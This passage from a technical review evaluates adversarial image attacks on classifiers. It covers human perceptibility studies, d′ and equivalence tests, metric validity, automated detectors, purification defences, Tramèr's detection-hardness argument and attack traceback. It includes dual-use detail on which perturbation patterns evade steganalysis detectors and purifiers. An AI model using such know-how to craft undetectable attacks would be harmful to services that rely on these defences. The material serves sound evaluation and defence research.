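| Annotations | 9,991 | 10,209 | 10,169 |
| Detection rate, all attacks | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

The headline figure of 75.9% overstates how visible adversarial images are, because 13 of the 23 settings are backdoor triggers, including solid patches that participants caught about nine times in ten in every condition. For attacks that mislead an ordinary classifier with noise, the average was 62.0% when participants saw the original alongside and 49.4% when they saw other clean images for reference.

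Those are still high rates for alterations that papers call imperceptible. Liu and colleagues conclude that a cap of 8 allows noise that people notice, and transfer attacks usually use a cap of 16. This conclusion is less certain for large photographs, because most of the test images were small and noise was harder to see in the larger ImageNet pictures. Liu and colleagues call Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet quite stealthy.

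The participants were senior and graduate students at three institutions, and some of them knew about adversarial attacks. Liu and colleagues chose them to resemble system administrators. Members of the public might miss more adversarial images, or they might flag more images of every kind, including unaltered ones.

### Correcting for suspicion

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because anyone can catch every altered image by flagging them all. The usual way to combine the two is the sensitivity index, d′ (read "d-prime"), from signal detection theory:

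d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about +1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The theory assumes that every image arouses some suspicion, that the amount varies between viewings, and that a person flags the image when their suspicion exceeds a threshold. d′ is the gap between the average suspicion for altered images and for clean ones, in standard deviations, so a d′ of 0 means that people can't tell the two kinds apart. A warier person has a lower threshold and flags more images of both kinds, but this doesn't change d′.

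With the original alongside, participants noticed Carlini and Wagner's attack 23.3% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The z values are −0.73 and −1.62, so d′ is 0.89. Without any reference, they flagged 32.6% of images with the WaNet warp, but also 23.7% of clean images. The z values are −0.45 and −0.72, so d′ is only 0.27, despite the higher rate of detection.

| Case | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
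|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, original alongside | 23.3% | 5.2% | 0.89 |
| WaNet, other clean images for reference | 17.8% | 12.5% | 0.23 |
| WaNet, no reference | 32.6% | 23.7% | 0.27 |
| All attacks, original alongside | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.33 |
| All attacks, other clean images for reference | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.46 |
| All attacks, no reference | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.18 |

Participants flag WaNet images as altered nearly twice as often when they no longer have reference images, but d′, which measures how well they distinguish altered images from clean ones, barely changes. They have become more willing to call any image altered without getting better at spotting the warp.

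In the last two rows, d′ falls from 1.46 with reference images to 1.18 without them. By this measure, people without reference images were worse at telling altered images from clean ones, as one would expect. The detection rate rose from 62.2% to 67.9%, but the false-alarm rate rose by twice as much. Liu and colleagues had expected people without reference images to be the easiest to fool, but they conclude from the higher detection rate that their results reject the claim that adversarial images slip past people who don't know the dataset.

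These values of d′ are rough because the published false-alarm rates pool all six datasets, which differ a lot. With no reference, participants flagged 48.8% of the clean images from MNIST-M, a set of digits on busy coloured backgrounds, but under 5.5% of those from ImageNet. Suppose they flagged 23.7% of the ImageNet images from some attack, which equals the pooled false-alarm rate. The pooled rate would give a d′ of 0, making the attack seem undetectable, while ImageNet's own rate would give at least 0.88. A tester should compute d′ within each dataset and then average the results.

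The figure for Carlini and Wagner is also somewhat doubtful. Liu and colleagues give 28.5% for WaNet and 23.3% for Carlini and Wagner in the side-by-side condition, yet a few lines later they treat WaNet as the stealthiest attack there. If they swapped the two numbers, d′ for Carlini and Wagner becomes 1.06. The ordering of the two attacks is uncertain even without a swap. If the annotations were spread evenly, each attack received about 390 in that condition, so each rate has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points.

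Comparing two images is a different task from judging one, and the simple formula for d′ doesn't put results from both on exactly the same scale. It is safest to compare d′ between attacks tested in the same condition.

### Showing that people can't tell

Calling an attack imperceptible means claiming that any visible difference between altered and clean images is too small to matter. An ordinary significance test can't establish that, because if the study is small enough, no attack will produce a significant difference. Suppose participants flag 6 of 20 altered images and 3 of 20 clean ones. The difference isn't statistically significant, even though they flagged the altered images twice as often.

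An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The evaluator fixes a margin in advance, and the claim succeeds only if the data rule out a difference larger than the margin. Say the claim is that people flag altered images at most 5 percentage points more often than clean ones, and that both true rates are 10%. The number of judgments needed of each kind is then about

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.05² ≈ 445

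where 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the claim and 0.842 to an 80% chance of confirming it if it's true. The formula treats judgments as independent. Since each person makes many, a real study needs more.

Fazlija and colleagues apply this reasoning to ratings. Each participant sees 50 real and 50 adversarial images, one at a time, and rates each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack passes if the average ratings for the two kinds differ by no more than 0.2, after a statistical model adjusts for people having seen different images. The researchers based this margin on the first three experiments, where they repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants and checked how much the average rating of real images varied between groups. The margin therefore reflects the noise in such studies, and nobody has shown that a moderator would start to report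 pictures at a gap of 0.2.

The studies tested six unrestricted attacks, which have no norm bound and are meant to make natural-looking changes. Three recolour the picture: SemAdv shifts its hue and saturation, while cAdv and NCF recolour separate regions. The other three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. For these six attacks, 346 people completed the task. A seventh study with 50 more people covered GA-DMI-FSA, a transfer attack.

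| Attack | Mean rating, real images | Mean rating, adversarial images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| SemAdv | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 0.49 | −0.52 | 1.01 |

None of the seven passed the equivalence test. Failing doesn't by itself prove that a difference exists, since a small study would fail even without one. That caveat hardly matters here, because the smallest gap is five times the margin.

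The real photographs came from the same collection every time, yet their average rating fell from about 1.0 to as low as 0.49 when the altered images were subtler. Participants who couldn't easily spot the altered images began to doubt the real photographs too. Each study therefore needs its own unaltered control images, because a false-alarm rate borrowed from another study may be far off, even if both studies used the same pictures.

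The attacks were probably easier to notice than they would be against an ordinary classifier. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks had to change the images more. They note that the colour changes look less pronounced in the attacks' original papers, and suggest that the tougher classifier or flattering examples in those papers may explain the difference. The study also provides no direct evidence about PGD or MI under a cap of 16. The same procedure would work for them unchanged, at about £215 per attack.

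### Finding the point at which a change becomes visible

A detection rate applies to a single perturbation strength. Sen and colleagues looked for the just-noticeable difference, the strength at which a person first sees the change. Each participant started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation one step at a time, stopping when it became visible. They could return to the original at any time.

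Eight of the ten perturbations were artificial. Each changed a fixed set of colour values by the same number of levels, moving dark values up and light values down. This allows a test of every Lp norm at once, because two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same size for any p. If any of these norms accurately measured what people see, participants would notice both perturbations at the same level.

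The median participant noticed changes to 288 red values at 62 levels when the changes were scattered at random over the cat picture, but at 37 levels when they were around the cat's eyes. No choice of p can account for this difference, because the norm doesn't depend on where the changes are.

The panda picture gave an even odder result. Participants noticed a change to a 101-by-101-pixel square in the middle at a median of 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at a median of 9.5. By any norm, changing more pixels should not make the alteration harder to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made the change easier to notice against the black-and-white animal, which fits with vision research on contrast.

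Some norms still do better than others. Sen and colleagues compared how much each measure varied across all the just-noticeable images, since a perfect measure wouldn't vary at all. The L3 norm, with p set to 3, varied least, ahead of SSIM and of a distance based on Inception v3's features. Two of the medians for the panda suggest why:

| Norm | 288 scattered red values, changed by 57.5 | All 268,203 values, changed by 9.5 | Ratio of larger to smaller |
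|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 976 | 4,920 | 5.0 |
| L3 | 380 | 613 | 1.6 |
| L∞ | 57.5 | 9.5 | 6.1 |

People found these two changes equally hard to see, so a good measure would give them the same size. L2 gives too much weight to the widespread change and L∞ to the concentrated one, while L3 lies in between. Its exponent of 3 is also well above the 1.3 to 1.5 that Eilers and colleagues arrived at without participants, in a study that tested values of p only up to 2.

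This is weak evidence for switching to L3. It comes from three photographs and 42 people, the L3 values still varied considerably, and most of the perturbations look nothing like an attack. People also notice a change more easily when they watch it grow than when they judge a finished picture. The negative result is much stronger, since one clear counterexample is enough to show that a norm doesn't match human vision.

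The experiment also supports an earlier worry about metrics built on classifiers. When people could just notice the change to the macaw, PGD had moved the picture by a distance of 13.6 in Inception v3's features, while scattered red dots had moved it by 1.8. This is an extreme case because PGD computed its perturbation against Inception v3, but it shows that a feature-based distance can make an attack look several times more visible than it is.

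### Which metrics predict what people notice

Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about whether a metric can replace human judges. Laidlaw and colleagues are the most optimistic. They showed people 2,800 pairs of images from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and collected 14,000 annotations. An attack's average LPIPS, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

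Liu and colleagues found that it depends on the attacks and on what the observer can see. Their rank correlations between a metric and the detection rate include these:

| Metric | All attacks, original alongside | All attacks, other clean images | All attacks, no reference | Noise only, other clean images | Noise only, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
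| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

For PSNR and SSIM, a good correlation is strongly negative. The correlations weaken steadily across the first three columns because all of these metrics use the original image, and the participants had less and less information about it. Among noise-based attacks, which differ mainly in how much noise they add, the correlations are stronger again, and even PSNR correlates well.

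The exception is L∞, which predicts almost nothing among noise attacks. Six of them ran with a cap of 8 and have the same L∞ to the precision that Liu and colleagues report, so L∞ can't explain why people notice some of those six more than others. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a slightly larger L∞ than those six, yet in side-by-side viewing participants noticed it far less often than the average noise attack. The fairly high 0.68 in the first column probably comes from the solid patches, which have a very large L∞ and very high detection rates.

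Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 full-reference metrics with people's ratings of individual images. TOPIQ, a metric built on a neural network, did best overall, but its correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and below 0.14 in absolute value for the other four attacks. The researchers conclude that no existing full-reference metric can reliably replace human judgment.

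Much of the gap between 0.94 and these figures comes from differences in what the researchers correlated. Laidlaw and colleagues averaged over all images from an attack and deliberately included weak, medium and strong versions, which created large differences that a metric could detect. Fazlija and colleagues used the metric to rank single images from one attack at one setting. Their participants also never saw the original images, while all 15 metrics use them.

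Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlations. NCF's images had fewer than two ratings each on average, and an average of one or two opinions is unreliable whatever the metric. But noise can't fully explain the low correlations, because AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each and the best of the 15 metrics still had a correlation of only 0.10.

One of their other results deserves less weight than they give it. They also evaluated the six attacks with metrics that compare whole sets of images, and NCF, the most visible attack, scored best. Its Fréchet distance (the same formula as FID, with features from a different network) was 147, against 1,865 for AdvPP, the least visible. But each set contained only the images on which the attack had succeeded, so about 2,700 NCF images and 240 AdvPP images were compared with the same 2,966 originals. Small sets inflate a Fréchet distance, and 240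 photographs can't cover the scenes in 2,966. SemAdv, with about 420 images, had the second-largest distance. The ranking may mostly reflect how often each attack succeeded.

Evaluators can therefore use metrics to rank variants of one noise attack, or to rule out hopeless settings before paying for participants, but metrics can't show that a new kind of perturbation goes unnoticed.

An AI model that can view images has similar limits. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructions based on those for their participants and had it rate every picture on the same scale, for under a fifth of a cent each. It accepted 96% of the real photographs and flagged about nine in ten images from four of the attacks, but only 29% of those from AdvPP. It gave the AdvPP images an average rating of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people had given them −0.52. Newer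 models may do better, but someone who relied on GPT-4o's ratings would have judged AdvPP stealthy.

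## Testing whether automated detectors notice

A detection program can catch changes that no person would see, because it adds up faint evidence from thousands of pixels. Suppose neighbouring pixels in a clear sky typically differ by 2 levels, so the average squared difference is 4. If an attacker adds +1 or −1 at random to every pixel, nobody will see the change, but the average squared difference rises to 6. Over 10,000 pairs of pixels, chance moves that average by only about 0.06, so a rise of 2 is easy to measure.

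A detector doesn't have the original image, so it can't directly measure how much noise an attack added. It has to rely on what clean photographs are usually like, and some of those are grainy. Useful detectors therefore measure patterns that are rare in ordinary pictures. They may miss a visible change that lacks these patterns, as might happen with a colour tint.

### What detectors measure

Frequency detectors use a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves of different fineness and direction. They keep the strength of each wave (the spectrum) and discard its position. An attack may scatter its changes irregularly over the picture but still strengthen the same waves every time. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that the changes made by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, are not obvious in the pixels but are systematic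 in the spectrum.

Steganalysis detects messages hidden in pictures. Hiding a message often changes pixel values by only a single level. A typical detection method predicts each pixel from its neighbours, then counts how often each combination of neighbouring prediction errors occurs. SRM, an established set of such statistics, has 34,671 numbers per image. Newer programs such as SRNet are neural networks that learn their own statistics from examples. They avoid the steps where an ordinary classifier averages neighbouring values, because averaging would remove the faint signal.

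Other detectors use the classifier's activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce a label. If the classifier labels an altered image of a panda "bus", the image's activations may still differ from those of real bus images. Feinman and colleagues defined two such measures on the final layer, according to *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*. One estimates how common an image's activations are among known images, and the other estimates how uncertain the network is.

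Filter-based detectors, such as the one in *Feature Squeezing*, can fail if the perturbation is too large for the filter to remove. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the colour levels of PGD's images at ε = 16, the classifier still mislabelled 100% of them. If the label is wrong both before and after filtering, the two outputs may be too similar for the detector to flag the image. The same detector could therefore catch a one-level perturbation but miss a much larger one.

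### Whether larger perturbations are easier to detect

*DEEPSEC* (Ling et al., 2019), which presents a platform for comparing attacks and defences, reports that larger perturbations aren't necessarily easier to detect, but the experiments behind this are weak. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) recommends disregarding the main results except as evidence about transfer, because Ling and colleagues computed the attacks on undefended models and replayed them against the defences.

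That objection matters less to someone who studies transfer attacks, but two others still apply. Some caps hardly constrain the attacker. With a cap of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn any picture solid grey. The paper also gives no error bars. When Carlini ran the platform's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so small differences between attacks mean little.

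Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, provide better evidence for the same conclusion. They trained three steganalysis detectors on 15,651 ImageNet photographs, each paired with a version altered by FGSM. They then attacked 1,000 other photographs with white-box access. The attacks had no fixed cap on distortion, and FGSM and PGD increased it only until the classifier gave a wrong label. The table shows detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The RMS column is calculated from the mean L2. SCRMQ1 is a colour version of SRM.

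| Attack | Mean L2 | RMS | SRM | SCRMQ1 | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 0.74 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| DDN | 186 | 0.48 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97 | 0.25 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| PGD | 84 | 0.22 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |

These perturbations are small. If a PGD perturbation has an L2 norm of 84, it changes at most 84² = 7,056 of the image's 150,528 values, since each changed value moves by at least one level. SRNet still flagged 93.3% of PGD's images, about the same share as for FGSM, whose perturbations were more than three times as large. DDN, an attack that searches for a small L2 distance, also changed the images less than FGSM did, but the two older detectors caught its images more often than FGSM's, even though they were trained only on FGSM.

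The detectors also caught DDN, which produces whole-number pixel values without a separate rounding step. This suggests that they weren't just detecting the rounding step shared by FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Bonnet and colleagues then tried to evade detection by borrowing methods for hiding messages in images, which put changes where steganalysis has most trouble finding them. The perturbations grew, but detection rates fell. In the strongest cases, SCRMQ1 flagged adversarial images about as often as unaltered ones. The adversarial images fooled the classifier about as often as before. A larger perturbation can therefore be harder to detect if its pattern is less unusual.

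### What happens when the cap changes

For a single attack, a larger cap tends to make detection easier. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this with AutoAttack and a frequency detector. One version of the detector analyses only the image, and another analyses the grids of activations inside the classifier. Both can use a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether to flag the image.

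The paper gives the share of adversarial images that the detector missed, but not the false-alarm rate. A reader can recover it from the F1 score, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of adversarial images flagged, FN the number missed, and FP the number of clean images flagged. The miss rates are almost all multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests 300 images of each kind. For AutoAttack at ε = 8 on 64-by-64 ImageNet pictures, the image-only detector missed 13 of 300 and had an F1 of 0.8142. That gives 118 false alarms, or 39%. The other caps give these rates:

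| ε | Image only: detection | Image only: false alarms | Activations: detection | Activations: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.7% | 39.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 41.7% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 46.7% | 97.0% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 45.3% | 45.7% | 94.3% | 16.0% |

At ε = 1, people can't see the perturbation, and the image-only detector does no better than guessing. But the detector that uses activations catches 94% of the adversarial images, with 16% false alarms.

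Lorenz and colleagues describe the detection of AutoAttack at ε = 8 as close to perfect. This is fair for the version of the detector with access to activations. The image-only version did well on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 pictures, with no misses and about 8% false alarms. On ImageNet, it flagged at least a third of the clean pictures at every size tested. Detection improved with resolution, as the paper claims. The miss rate fell from 11% at 32 by 32 to 0.7% at 128 by 128, while the share of false alarms stayed about the same.

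Their preferred measure, the share of images that fool the classifier and also escape the detector, doesn't count false alarms. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with more categories, the image-only detector missed just 10% of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, but its recovered false-alarm rate was 90%, so it flagged nearly every picture, attacked or not.

In the ImageNet tests, the detectors also did no better than chance against DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, whether they used images or activations. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that these attacks are much harder to detect than AutoAttack. But in the steganalysis experiment, SRNet caught 94.5% of the images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, even though the average change was a quarter of a level. SRNet had trained on at least ten times as many examples and on larger pictures. So escaping one detector is weak evidence that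 an attack would escape another.

The recovered false-alarm rates also differ between attacks, which suggests that Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate detector for each. A real service wouldn't know which attack to train for. The steganalysis test is more realistic in this respect because its detectors were trained on only one of the four attacks.

### Four query attacks under the same cap

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, measured how well four attacks survived compression and evaded automatic detection and human inspection. All four query the target model and use its confidence scores, so they aren't transfer attacks. Each was meant to make a classifier label a cat as a dog, under an L∞ cap of 0.1 (25.5 levels). For each attack, the frequency detector had to separate 150 adversarial images from clean ones. The last column gives the share of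 images that kept their effect after JPEG compression, meaning the classifier's confidence fell by less than 0.05.

| Attack | Detection rate | Share of flags that were right | Reported AUC | Survived JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 1% | 3% | 0.50 | 18.7% |
| SimBA | 26% | 80% | 0.63 | 2.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | 47% | 100% | 0.73 | 1.3% |
| Square | 91% | 99% | 0.96 | 15.3% |

Detection rates range from 1% to 91% under the same cap, and the attacks' spectra help explain why. The Square attack starts from a noise pattern that leaves high-frequency traces, while SimBA-DCT works on low frequencies and leaves a bright square in that part of the spectrum. In a survey at half the cap, people found SimBA-DCT's changes the hardest to see and SimBA's much easier, but the detector caught SimBA-DCT more often than SimBA.

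Panebianco and colleagues claim that ECLIPSE, the attack they introduce, is perfectly stealthy against this kind of detector because the AUC is 0.50. AUC is normally the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.50 would mean that the scores don't help tell the two apart. But all four reported values are almost exactly the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images passed. For SimBA-DCT, that average is (0.47 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.735. They therefore seem to have computed AUC from yes-or-no answers at one threshold.

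If so, the AUC for ECLIPSE shows only that the detector flagged almost nothing at that threshold, and a lower threshold might have caught more. Detectors often flag too few images when clean images dominate the data, and the reported accuracies imply roughly seven clean images for each adversarial one. This imbalance also makes accuracy a poor measure. The detector was 87% accurate on ECLIPSE even though it caught only 1% of the ECLIPSE images.

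According to the paper's conclusion, ECLIPSE succeeded on 89% of images after JPEG compression, but that figure is the share of images for which the classifier's confidence in the wrong label fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as that confidence passes 0.5, so a drop smaller than 0.3 could still stop an image from fooling the classifier. Compression may also remove the trace that a detector relies on. If a service compresses pictures on upload, it makes sense to measure both detection and success on the compressed copies.

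### Defences that remove the perturbation

A purification defence tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. NRP is a neural network trained to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tested both at ε = 16. The table gives the share of images that the classifier mislabelled after purification.

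| Images | After NRP | After DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| PGD | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| PI | 93.3% | 20.4% |
| BIA | 2.6% | 20.0% |
| RFA | 21.0% | 69.4% |
| CDA | 3.9% | 62.0% |

NRP stops nearly all of CDA's images but few of PGD's, while DiffPure works far better against PGD than against CDA. The cap is the same for every attack, so the difference must come from the pattern. DiffPure's noise probably swamps PGD's fine grain, while broader changes such as RFA's smooth shading survive it. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because DiffPure stops most of BIA's images. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a defence can fit too closely to attacks like those used to develop it.

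Part of each figure is ordinary error. Purification slightly damages clean photographs, and the classifier mislabels 8.3% of them after DiffPure. PGD's 13.1% is 4.8 points higher. CDA's 3.9% against NRP is odd because it is lower than the error rate on clean photographs.

One could turn a purifier into a detector by raising an alarm whenever purification changes the label. If the classifier labels every clean photograph correctly before purification, the first row gives the false-alarm rate. The detector would miss any adversarial image whose wrong label stayed the same after purification. With DiffPure, it could miss up to 62% of CDA's images and up to 13% of PGD's.

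### Why robust detection is hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, argues that spotting an adversarial image isn't much easier than labeling it correctly if the detector has to withstand every possible attack under a cap on the size of the change to the image.

In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on a photograph at distance ε if it labels the clean photograph correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr proves that anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. For a detector that is robust at 8 levels, the classifier works as follows:

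1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has changed a photograph by at most 4 levels. The detector accepts the original, which is within 4 levels of the incoming image, so the search must find at least one image. Any image it finds is within 4 levels of the incoming image and so within 4 + 4 = 8 levels of the original. The detector is robust at 8 levels and has accepted this image, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

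Tramèr's proof gives reviewers a way to check a detector's claimed performance. It shows that a 
detector can be turned into a classifier that resists attacks half as large, although the search this requires would take far too long in practice. Subtracting the detector's false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the original classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% gives the new classifier's minimum accuracy under attack. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% at an L2 distance of 4 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), which implies a classifier that is right at least 56% of the time under attacks at distance 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was right 10% of the time. Either the detector's designers had made a huge advance in classification, or they had tested it with attacks that were too weak.

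In a check of 14 published detectors, the reported results for 12, including the one from *Feature Squeezing*, implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. Most of the papers had tested only attacks that ignored the detector, which makes measured detection rates optimistic.

The argument has three main assumptions:

- **Distance.** Going from one image to another through a third can't be shorter than going directly. This holds for L2 and L∞ but not for the usual measure of a pasted patch's size.
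- **Attacker.** The detector must withstand every image within the cap, including images that no known attack would find.
- **Computation.** The classifier may search for as long as it needs.

The last assumption is the most open to dispute. If unlimited searching made robust classification easy, an impressive but slow classifier would be no surprise, and the check would no longer be convincing. Tramèr doesn't rule this out, but he cites evidence that training data, not computing power, limits robust classifiers. Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match his result. One classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4 levels, and one detector reaches 37% at 8 levels.

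SRNet's detection rates of over 93% are consistent with the theorem because they cover only four particular attacks, whereas the theorem is about every image within a given distance of the original. A reviewer can accept that SRNet catches today's PGD images and still doubt that it would catch every image that close.

### How many alarms are correct

Most detector studies use a much larger share of adversarial images than a real service would receive. Suppose one image in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 images:

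| | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 4,995 |

The detector raises 5,090 alarms, and only 95 (about 2%) are correct. If the service blocked every flagged image, it would turn away about 50 innocent users for each attacker. It could still use the detector as a first filter, since checking 5,090 images is much less work than checking 100,000.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common adversarial images are. If one image in ten is adversarial, about 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If one in a thousand is, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct.

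An attack that SRNet catches 93% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate might fare much better against a service that can tolerate only 0.1%. To test this, an evaluator should set the detector's threshold to give the false-alarm rate the service could accept, then measure the detection rate. Setting the threshold this way requires many clean images. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 of them, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms.

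## Tracing an adversarial image to its attack and its source model

When a detector flags an image, or someone notices a wrong label in the logs, an investigator may want to know how the attacker made the image. Traceback is the attempt to work this out from the image itself. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) lists three things an investigator might recover: the attack algorithm, the model used to compute the image, and settings such as the norm bound.

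Researchers usually treat traceback as a classification task. They run several known attacks on clean photographs and label each adversarial image with the attack that produced it, such as PGD or CDA. They then train a classifier, the tracer, on most of these images and measure how often it predicts the correct attack for the rest.

### Naming one of 24 attacks

Zhao and colleagues picked 500 photographs at random and altered each one separately with PGD and each of the 23 transfer attacks in their benchmark, which gave 12,000 adversarial images. For each attack, they used 400 images for training and 100 for testing. The tracer was a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 they used as the surrogate.

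It identified the right attack for 60.4% of the test images, compared with 4.2% for random guessing. It identified the right family for 75.6%, while a random guess at the attack would land in the right family about 19% of the time because most families have five members.

The overall accuracy combines very different results for different attacks. The tracer identified the five generative attacks every time, since a generator adds nearly the same pattern to every photograph. Those attacks supply 500 of the 2,400 test images, so the accuracy on the other 19 attacks is 50%. Accuracy was low for PI, which closely resembles MI and NI, and for the input augmentation attacks, whose mixture of fine and coarse patterns overlaps with the patterns of several other attacks.

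If both scores come from the same set of answers, 38% of the tracer's wrong answers named another attack from the correct family, compared with about 15% expected from random errors. This supports the sorting of attacks into families. In an earlier account of the benchmark, Zhao and colleagues present the classification test as a check on that sorting. Ten graduate students who compared pairs of adversarial images also tended to find attacks from the same family more alike. Still, 62% of the tracer's errors crossed a family boundary, so the families are far from fully distinct.

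### Tracing an attack from the wrong labels

Zhao and colleagues also tried to identify the attack without using the image, from the categories that a classifier ranked highest for it. The tracer here was a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that finds boundaries between groups of data points. Its accuracy depended on how many of the top categories it received:

| Categories used | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
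|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 14.6% | 17.9% | 18.5% | 18.1% | 17.4% | 17.0% |

They conclude that five categories work best because fewer contain too little information and more add noise, but the data don't establish this. With 2,400 test images, an accuracy of 18.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points, and every result from 3 to 1,000 categories falls within it. The gap between 5 and 10 categories is about ten correctly classified images.

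All six SVMs faced the same images, so a fairer way to compare two of them is to count the images that only one got right. The gap between 5 and 1,000 categories is 36 images, which would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 340 images were classified correctly by just one of those two SVMs. Picking the best of six results after seeing them also slightly favours the winner. The only safe conclusion is that several categories work better than one.

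Not all five generative attacks are very easy to trace from the top category alone, at least with this SVM. Recognising all their images would take 500 correct answers, or 20.8% accuracy, even if the SVM got everything else wrong. With one category it reached only 14.6%, or about 350 correct answers. Classifiers label almost all of CDA's images "harp", and Zhao and colleagues infer that generative attacks are very easy to trace even from the top category alone. CDA may well be, but the SVM must often have missed images from some of the other four.

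For attacks that adapt to each picture, the wrong label seems to depend more on the classifier than on the attack. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) compared the labels that PGD and the Square attack produced on the same model and found similar distributions for every category checked. For example, both attacks most often turned a tench into category 389, which in ImageNet's usual numbering is another fish, the barracouta. An investigator can therefore learn something from the wrong label about which categories the classifier confuses, but very little about the attack.

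### How far to trust the 60%

The main result, 60% accuracy on 2,400 test images, has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the tracer certainly did much better than chance. But that margin is only correct if the images are independent. If the same 100 photographs supplied the test images for every attack, a photograph that makes one attack hard to trace may also make others hard to trace, which would make the true margin wider.

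Training can introduce more variation than sampling. When Nicholson and Emanuele trained the same network four times on adversarial images, its accuracy averaged 54.8% with a standard deviation of 15.6 points, so a single run could easily have given 40% or 70%. The tracer in the transfer benchmark may have been steadier. Its exact accuracy of 60.43% doesn't correspond to a whole number of images out of 2,400, so it could be an average over several runs.

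The split between training and test photographs also matters. Zhao and colleagues report 400 training and 100 test images per attack, which fits two different procedures. If they set aside the same 100 photographs for every attack, the training set contained none of the test scenes. If they drew a new split for each attack, the training set contained each test photograph about 18 times on average, altered by a different attack each time.

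This second procedure could either raise or lower the accuracy. Training on other versions of a photograph might help the tracer tell the picture from the perturbation. But a tracer that memorised scenes would associate each test photograph only with wrong answers, because the version made by the right attack is missing from its training set. Most later work avoids this uncertainty by setting aside whole photographs for testing.

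Some of the tracer's accuracy may also come from differences in the attacks' settings rather than in their central ideas, since the benchmark's attacks used different numbers of rounds and sometimes different surrogates. Each generative attack used a single trained generator, and the tracer may have learned to recognise that generator's pattern. If so, it might not recognise images from a new CDA generator trained from scratch.

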